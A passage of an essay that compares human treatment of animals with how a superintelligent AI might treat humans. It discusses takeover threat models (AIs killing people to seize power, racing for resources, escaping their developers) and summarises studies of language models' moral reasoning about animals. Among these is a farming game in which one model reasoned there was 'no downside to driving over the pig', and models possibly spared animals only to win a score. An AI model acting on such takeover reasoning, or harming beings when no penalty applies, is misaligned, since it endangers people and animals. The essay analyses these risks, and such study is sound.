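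Soares granted a good deal of this. He said he hadn't thought much about the question, and he considered it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans. But he doubted that people would survive that kind of care. Humans who decided to preserve nature might well change it deeply, for example to stop wild animals from suffering, and an AI might similarly end up preserving a facsimile of humanity.

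Yudkowsky and Soares develop this answer in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They note that even keen conservationists might remove child-killing mosquitoes from nature if they could. They also list ways an AI could satisfy a weak preference for "free people getting what they want" with terrible results. It could grant every wish within a budget, until someone wished for humanity's destruction. It could hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Or it could count nearly all living things as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

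Christiano replies to this line of argument that someone who is trying to help a creature, and finds that it hates the help, usually tries something else. Conservationists haven't always done so, and they saved the California condor by catching every wild one, which the birds presumably disliked. But nobody could explain the plan to a condor, whereas an AI could describe a proposed future to humans and ask whether they would rather die than live in it. This supports Christiano's reply, as long as the AI cares about what people say they want and not just about whether they exist.

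If an AI cared enough about humans to spend only a trillionth of its resources on them, that would also limit what it could do for them. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), from Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep untrustworthy AIs under control, estimates that preserving Earth as it is would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources. Letting industry boil the oceans while people lived in a shelter would take less. Keeping people only as digital copies of their brains might take about a trillionth. An AI that cared very little would tend to choose the option that used the fewest resources, much as egg producers chose the cheapest option when they replaced barren cages with slightly larger ones.

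A small concern for humans also doesn't protect them if killing people helps an AI seize power. Redwood Research puts the chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive at about 85%, but estimates that a takeover would still kill about half of all people on average. It gives a 25% chance of extinction, with roughly 15 percentage points from industrial expansion, 5 from the takeover itself and 4 from AIs that want people dead. Redwood calls its notes on these estimates low-effort and the subject very speculative. One commenter who shared many of the same intuitions put the chance of even a small motive at no more than 10–15%. Nobody has observed such a motive in a superintelligence, so there is no good way to choose between the two figures.

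### Competing AIs

These calculations assume one AI with one budget. If there are several AIs, each might find restraint as hard as a slaughterhouse owner whose rivals keep using the cheaper gas.

Suppose that two equally large AIs each double in size every month, and one pauses for a month to protect Earth's climate. The pause makes almost no difference to the AIs as a group in the long run, but the one that paused ends up with a third of the total instead of half. If the two are at war, it could lose everything. Christiano thinks this kind of conflict is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Redwood Research agrees that a small concern for humans might not be enough to protect them if AIs were racing to build industry and couldn't coordinate.

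Soares expects less of this, because he thinks one AI could gain a decisive lead quickly. A lone AI would have no rivals to outcompete it, but it could still be a product of competition between AI companies. Yudkowsky writes that if OpenAI made an AI that escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Companies want AIs that keep working on hard problems, and he argues that such an AI will want all the sunlight it can get.

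For farmers, the usual solution to this problem is a rule that binds everyone, such as California's standards for pork. Competing AIs could make similar agreements, perhaps more easily than farmers if the AIs can inspect each other's programs. But they would first have to want to protect humans, and an AI that didn't could refuse to sign or demand something in return.

*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) gives a reason to expect AIs to be cooperative. It describes a hypothetical group of equally capable foragers whose luck varies. After a big haul, the last few mouthfuls do little for the forager who found them but could save a companion from starving. Foragers who share survive their bad days because others feed them, while those who don't share die off. Selection could favour cooperative AIs in the same way.

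It is less clear that this would help humans, because sharing food benefits the sharer only if the companion may one day have food to spare. People are very good at cooperating with each other and still farm animals. American pork producers, for example, worked together to challenge California's rules on the size of sows' pens in the Supreme Court.

### Who would press an AI to spare humans

Animals owe most of their protection to people who argued, voted or sued for them. Those people had votes, money and access to the courts because they belonged to the dominant species, and a superintelligence might deny humans all of these. Humans, unlike animals, could at least plead their own case in a language it understood. That has not always been enough among people. Yudkowsky mentions the Native Americans, who could talk to Europeans and trade with them but lost their land anyway.

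Other AIs are the nearest equivalent to animal campaigners. If some of them cared about humans, they might not have to persuade the rest. Conservation charities often protect land by buying it. An AI with a millionth of the solar system's resources could similarly buy the sunlight that reaches Earth, about 2,200 times over. This would work only if the more powerful AIs respected its property and didn't regard humans as a threat.

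There might also be no such minority. Campaigns for animals began with a few people, such as Bentham and Ruth Harrison, whose opinions were unusual for their time. If the AIs in power were mostly copies of one model, they could agree about humans more closely than people have ever agreed about animals.

Aliens might conceivably pay an AI to keep humans alive, a possibility Redwood Research mentions along with "acausal trade", in which agents that can't communicate each do what the other would want because they predict that the other will do the same. Soares thinks an AI might plausibly store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, although he notes that this is seldom what people have in mind when they ask why an AI would kill them. An AI that spared humans for payment would not be showing restraint, and humans would be relying on buyers nobody has ever detected.

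Humans could try to give a superintelligence a reason to spare them by trading with it. The economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 26 hours of labour to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia needs only 25 hours and Sylvania 45. But Ricardo's result assumes that both countries go on existing. A superintelligence could instead take humanity's land and sunlight and use them itself. It would gain by doing so if it could make anything more valuable with them than humans could, which seems very likely.

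Humans might also be able to threaten an AI into sparing them, but only until it is dominant enough to have nothing to fear from them. Becoming that dominant might take months or years. During that time, people's power to retaliate would give the AI a reason to bargain with them and also a reason to attack them first. Christiano thinks killing most humans might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict, while a very powerful one could keep them harmless for much less than a trillionth of its resources. Soares thinks even a powerful AI would find it easier to get rid of humans than to watch them closely enough to stop them building a rival.

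John Clark Levin, responding to Redwood Research's notes, also expects humans to fight back. He thinks an AI is unlikely to care enough about humans to avoid killing everyone but too little to mind killing billions, so he predicts either relatively few deaths or extinction. Wolves are a discouraging precedent, because they threatened people's livestock and people responded by exterminating them across much of Europe and the United States.

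The best time to bargain would therefore be early, while an AI still needed human cooperation and before it could safely attack. Redwood Research suggests that AIs that value resources now much more than resources later would be more willing to make such deals. Humans would also need the deal to last after they had lost the power to enforce it. The Supreme Court ruling that protected the snail darter, for example, lasted only 15 months before a new law overrode it.

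## What a superintelligence would know and care about

A deal that humans can no longer enforce lasts only as long as the AI wants to keep it. Its choice would depend on what it believes about humans and what it cares about, and a superintelligence could differ from people in both.

### Settling the doubt about sentience

If a superintelligence had any factual doubt about whether humans are sentient, it could probably reduce that doubt a great deal. Humans can say where it hurts and how badly, whereas researchers had to draw conclusions about crabs from how they rub their claws. Humans would also meet all eight of Birch's criteria, and a superintelligence could study their brains in far more detail than any scientist has managed.

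An AI might give less weight to what humans say about their feelings than people expect. Descartes considered speech the only certain sign of thought, but language models now talk fluently about feelings, and many people don't take this as proof that the models have any, because they learned to talk that way from human writing. An AI that knew this about the models it was developed from might be slow to believe what humans told it. Humans have a good answer, which is that they invented their words for pain instead of copying them from another species, presumably because they had something to describe.

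The AI might also reason as Brian Key did when he argued that fish don't feel pain because they lack a cortex like ours. If it traced its own feelings to some feature of its circuits and didn't find that feature in human brains, it might conclude that humans feel nothing.

Even if a superintelligence concluded that humans are sentient, it might still harm them. British slaughterhouses suffocate pigs, though no one doubts that pigs feel it. An exact understanding of pain would also make it easier to kill people painlessly, and an AI that cared only about suffering would not object to that.

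If a superintelligence concludes that humans feel nothing, or much less than the minds it could build, humans would lose any protection that rested on doubt. British law covers penaeid shrimps largely because so few people have studied them, and good research could as easily end the case for including them as strengthen it. The evidence that humans feel is much stronger, so research is less likely to end the case for protecting them.

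A superintelligence could know exactly what a person would lose by dying and still be unsure how much that loss ought to count. Similarly, John Newton wouldn't have learned that the slave trade was wrong from a better theory of the nervous system. If there are moral truths and reasoning can discover them, a superintelligence might settle the question, either for humans or against them. If there are no such truths, more intelligence might only make its existing values more consistent.

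Van Belle has low confidence that more sentient beings would be more moral. He points out that power corrupts, and that an AI could become very powerful without becoming any more conscious. He has high confidence that a community of superintelligences would vary more than humans do, with the best kinder and the worst more malicious than people can imagine. If he is right, how they treat humans would depend more on which of them is in charge than on how moral they are on average.

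### Reasoning with something to gain

People attribute slightly less mental capacity to cows when they are about to eat beef. A superintelligence would have no taste for beef and no history of eating it to justify, so it might judge humans more honestly than people judge cows. It could also guard against bias in ways that people can't. For example, before deciding what to do with Earth, it could ask copies of itself that didn't know what it stood to gain, much as medical researchers hide from doctors which patients got the drug.

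A superintelligence would have to want an honest answer about whether humans matter morally, though. An AI with almost any goal would have a use for land and energy, and so a motive to conclude that humans don't matter. Its intelligence would help it defend that conclusion. Malebranche was an able philosopher, and he argued that animals feel nothing even when they cry out. The best protection against this is for the AI to give up little by treating humans well, because it would then gain little by deceiving itself.

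Training can also shift an AI's beliefs without giving it new evidence. Companies train chat models not to claim minds of their own. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026) found that small models trained this way rated the minds of animals at 4.04 out of 10 on average, while people rated them at 6.25. The training seems to have lowered the models' ratings of animals along with their ratings of themselves, though nobody intended it to change their views of animals. It had no clear effect on their ratings of humans. An AI could acquire a low opinion of human minds by a similar accident, and it would have no motive to notice the mistake.

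### Why doubt needs sympathy

Robert Hooke was reluctant to repeat his experiment on a dog because the dog's suffering upset him. If Singer is right that altruism began as an evolved drive to protect relatives and neighbours, people feel for a whimpering dog partly because they evolved to respond to a crying child. Once someone cares about suffering, learning that a crab may suffer is likely to make them care about the crab too.

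Doubt about a being's moral status doesn't by itself make an agent care about harming it. An agent that doesn't care about harming anyone puts no weight on the harm in the first section's calculation, so the result is the same whether the probability is 10% or 90%. Better evidence that animals suffer would presumably not have changed the methods of Emanuel Klein, the physiologist who had no regard for their suffering.

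An AI without sympathy might still want to do what is right, whatever that turned out to be. Weatherson calls this motive a fetish when people have it, but one advantage for humans would be that the AI wouldn't need to find them appealing. Sympathy goes mostly to animals that people like, which is why octopuses, but not fly larvae, have supporters in the US Senate. Someone would have to build the motive into the AI, however, and its treatment of humans would then depend on what it considered wrong.

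### What a conservationist AI would keep

Some people hope that an AI would look after humans as conservationists look after nature. Yudkowsky and Soares mainly doubt that it would want to. They regard the wish to preserve nature as a quirk of human psychology, and they expect an AI to have quirks of its own that no one can predict.

They also argue that such a wish wouldn't help humans much. People campaign to save pandas, but few noticed when the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog went extinct. Which species people try to save depends on what else they value, such as beauty or usefulness, and an AI's choices would likewise depend on its other values. It might work hard to preserve some part of human life that people hardly care about.

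A conservationist may also want to improve the species they protect. Screwworm flies lay their eggs in living animals, and the larvae eat the host's flesh, causing extreme pain. Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether people with unlimited technology would leave this as it is. People might at least engineer the larvae to numb the host, or get the flies to lay their eggs in plants. An AI could find some human states of mind just as repellent, and produce a new breed of humans who never felt lonely or had no music.

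The historical record supports this view. American officials spent decades eradicating the screwworm from the United States by releasing huge numbers of sterilised flies, mainly to protect cattle, and few people objected on the fly's behalf. Some changes would be welcome, though, since many people would be glad to feel less lonely if they could choose to.

### Beings that might outrank humans

People often justify treating humans better than animals on the grounds that humans can reason, make art, plan their lives and perhaps feel deeper kinds of happiness. According to the moral extension argument, set out in an essay on LessWrong, a superintelligence that took this justification seriously might look for beings that surpass humans as humans surpass animals, with more intelligence, richer art, a greater capacity for happiness and no mental illness. By the same reasoning, those beings would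 deserve better treatment than humans. The AI could create or meet such beings, then give them the resources that humans live on.

Ordinary moral questions wouldn't reveal the danger of an AI that favors better beings over lesser ones. It would save a human before a puppy, would rather kill a mosquito than kick the puppy, and could give sensible advice on hospital budgets. Its principle would count against humans only once something better than a human existed.

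Some evidence suggests that language models think like this. In *Speciesism in AI* (2025), Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues told seven models that a human and a chimpanzee were dying of the same illness, with medicine for only one. They varied whether each patient had high or low mental capacity, kept the capacity to suffer the same, and asked each question 50 times. When the two patients had equal mental capacity, every model showed no preference. When the chimpanzee had more, five models favoured the chimpanzee and the other two showed no preference. The 296 Americans who had answered the same questions in an earlier study favoured the human each time.

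When choosing which of two sinking boats to save, the models also nearly always saved one human over as many as 100 dogs or pigs, and did so more consistently than American adults. The two results are consistent if the models value mental capacity and assume that humans have more of it than pigs. In that case, the same preference would count against the human if the other boat held a being with greater mental capacity.

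Jotautaitė and colleagues call this interpretation tentative. Their questions drew attention to mental capacity, which may have increased the weight the models gave it. The questionnaires may also have been in the models' training data, and newer models could answer differently.

One reply to the moral extension argument is that ability matters only up to a threshold, above which everyone counts equally. The philosopher John Rawls based equality on two "moral powers", the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity for a conception of the good, meaning a view of what makes life worth living. *Artificial Persons* (2026) distinguishes these powers from sentience as a ground of moral status, partly because people exercise them over a complete life. Rawls compared equality based on such powers to that of points inside a circle, which are all equally inside it even if some are closer to the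 edge. On this view, a superintelligence with both powers would have the same moral status as humans, despite its greater intelligence.

Human societies show that this way of thinking is possible. They put people far above pigs, yet their laws don't give a physicist a stronger right to life than a bricklayer. But humans chose a threshold that includes them, and they also protect babies, who don't yet have either of Rawls's powers. A superintelligence could set the threshold at some ability that no human has and treat humans as people treat pigs.

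Even if humans met the threshold for counting as equals, that would not settle how many equals there should be. An AI that wanted as many as possible might use all its resources to make minds just above the threshold, and human bodies would be an inefficient way to do that. It is also unclear how to count minds that can merge and divide. If a million people merged into one, the result might count once or a million times.

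Giving more capable minds more weight, but with diminishing returns, doesn't solve this. Suppose a mind with ten times human ability counts as two humans, one with a hundred times as three, and so on. A mind with a million times human ability then counts as only seven. If an AI could split it into a million human-sized minds, doing so would add the value of 999,993 humans.

These problems mostly affect an AI that adds up moral value. Many people who believe in equal status also believe that each person has a right not to be killed, even to make room for better or more numerous successors. Such a right gives much stronger protection, though it may not prevent harm done as a side effect, as in Hawking's example of the flooded anthill.

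The LessWrong essay's solution is to build AIs committed specifically to humanity's survival, much as a nation defends its own people without asking whether the world would be better off without them. That would protect humans whatever else came along. It would also teach AIs to favour a group for its own sake, which animal campaigners object to when humans do it. An AI that gave weight to any creature's suffering, without ranking creatures by ability, would be less of a threat to humans and animals, provided it didn't simply add the suffering up.

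### Good's rule and its payoff

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) credits I. J. Good with the "Meta-Golden Rule", the rule that people should treat their inferiors as they would like their superiors to treat them. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, clearly remembered hearing about it in the 1960s but couldn't find where Good had written it. He thought it was a wonderful idea, but most of his friends didn't believe in it because it is so hard to say what anyone gains by following it.

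The ordinary Golden Rule often benefits those who follow it because neighbours can return a favour. A hen can't return one, and a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet can't promise to reward the farmer for treating her well. Vinge suggested only that if humans managed to treat their inferiors as they would want superiors to treat them, their success might be some evidence of how plausible such kindness is. On that view, the treatment of hens and pigs is mostly discouraging evidence.

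Van Belle tries to supply the missing incentive with a principle he calls "recurprocity". A superintelligence may expect to build, or be replaced by, something more capable than itself, so it would treat humans well in the hope that its successor would treat it well in turn. He is highly confident in this principle, but it works only if the successor knows and cares how the AI treated humans. The AI might find it safer to design a loyal successor, or not to build one at all.

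The last AI in the chain is also a problem, because an AI that knew it would never have a superior would gain nothing by being kind. If the AI before it could foresee this, that AI would have nothing to gain either, and so on back to the first. The principle works only while each AI thinks that something more powerful may still come. An AI that followed the principle for that reason would be protecting itself, not showing restraint for humans' sake.

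Van Belle's "insurance" principle also appeals to the AI's interests. A superintelligence might preserve humans because they have experiences that depend on a living body and that it can't reproduce. Congress heard a similar argument for saving plants in 1973. Both arguments have the same weakness, which in this case is that the AI may learn to reproduce the experiences. Van Belle doubts that an AI would favour humans because they are its parents. He is more confident that it would judge people individually, which might help those who had treated animals well if it held the rest of humanity's treatment of animals against the species.

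### Learning from the record

Precedent could also influence AI more directly, because language models learn from what people write. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes the worry that models trained on stories about malicious AIs may come to expect AIs to be malicious and then act that way themselves. If so, a model might also learn from the history of farms and laboratories how the strong treat the weak.

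In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a small language model on a flattering version of that history. They used an AI to write about 3,000 documents, such as reports in which trusted institutions consider the welfare of animals and get better results by doing so. The documents contained no instructions to care about animals. After this training, the model scored 77% on a 26-question test of moral reasoning about animals. The same model scored 40% when it was trained instead on questions paired with compassionate answers. The effect carried over to compassion for humans, which the documents hadn't covered.

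The comparison is biased towards the documents, because the model trained on them saw about 27 times as much relevant text. Its advantage also disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples. The institutions were imaginary, whereas real archives contain some cases like the chimpanzees' retirement and many more like the exclusion of laboratory mice.

Training text may do less to teach a model concern for animals if it expresses doubt. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) compares wordings of similar content, such as a plain statement that there is an animal in a ventilation shaft and a report that sensor data suggests there may be one. In a small model, plain assertion strengthened later reasoning in favour of animals, and hedging weakened it. Scientists hedge most of what they write about pain in crabs, for good reason.

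Later training also affects a model's compassion for animals. Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, started with a model that had learned this compassion from such documents and scored 60.2% on the English part of a later version of the test. After further training in coding it scored 65.2%, but training in general helpfulness cut its score to 35.7%. The test has only thirty English questions about animals, but the drop is large, and it matters because companies train their models above all to be helpful. On a second test, of moral reasoning under uncertainty, the model with coding training scored 71.9% in English and the one with helpfulness training 46.4%, but the gap vanished when questions in Malay and Hindi were added.

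### How language models treat animals

*The Case for Animal-Friendly AI* (Ghose, Tse and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to score models' consideration for animals, found a rough hierarchy among species in two chatbots' answers. Jotautaitė and colleagues later showed 17 models 1,003 statements, such as a customer's praise for a soft pigskin jacket. The models classified 86% of the statements as speciesist (discriminating by species) but only 34% as morally wrong. They condemned the use of animals for fur more often than for meat (49% against 28%), as Westerners tend to. Since the models usually recognised the discrimination, more knowledge probably wouldn't have changed their verdicts.

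A model's behaviour can be less considerate than its opinions. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) had ten models use a travel agent's tools to serve customers who never mentioned animal welfare. Booking at random would have avoided attractions that exploit animals 65% of the time. The best model avoided them 64.7% of the time, and the worst about 19%. The researchers made the harmful attraction the closest match to each request, so an obedient agent would tend to book it, and the results don't prove indifference. When the models worked for a company that said it cared about animals, their avoidance rates rose by 17 to 77 percentage points.

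*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of whether a model will give something up for an animal. In this farming game, nine models directed tractors harvesting corn. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without using extra fuel or steer around it, which usually took two units of fuel. The tractors had fuel to spare. All nine models avoided nearly every rock, so they understood the controls.

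One version of the instructions told the models that the game would score their morality, without defining morality. Results with and without this line can be compared for six models that reason before answering. With it, five of the six drove over fewer than 6% of the animals they met. Without it, all six drove over more than 84%. DeepSeek V3.1 drove over 2.4% with the line and 100% without it. In one case without the line, its reasoning raised the question of whether it was supposed to avoid animals, noted that the instructions mentioned no penalty, and concluded that there was "no downside to driving over the pig".

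This is only a game, and the models may have spared animals to get a better score. But the results fit the idea that doubt about moral status changes behavior only where there is already some moral concern. The models worked out for themselves that morality might cover pigs, and most of them acted on it once they had a reason to care about morality. They didn't get that reason from thinking more. Switching on reasoning cut the share of animals that Claude Haiku 4.5 drove over from 94.3% to 4.5% with the morality line, but made almost no difference without it (100% against 98.4%).

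The concern was also easy to weaken. Adding four lines about how the tractor works, without mentioning animals, raised the rate at which Gemini 2.5 Flash drove over animals from about 4% to 39%. All nine models drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, and boars more often than pigs, perhaps because they treated the farm animals as somebody's property.

Some models also became less careful when avoiding animals took more fuel. Claude Sonnet 5 ran over 17% of animals when avoiding one took a single unit of fuel and 39% when it took eight. GPT-5.6 Terra still spared about 95% at the highest fuel requirement, and at the standard requirement it brought in more of its own corn than any other model.
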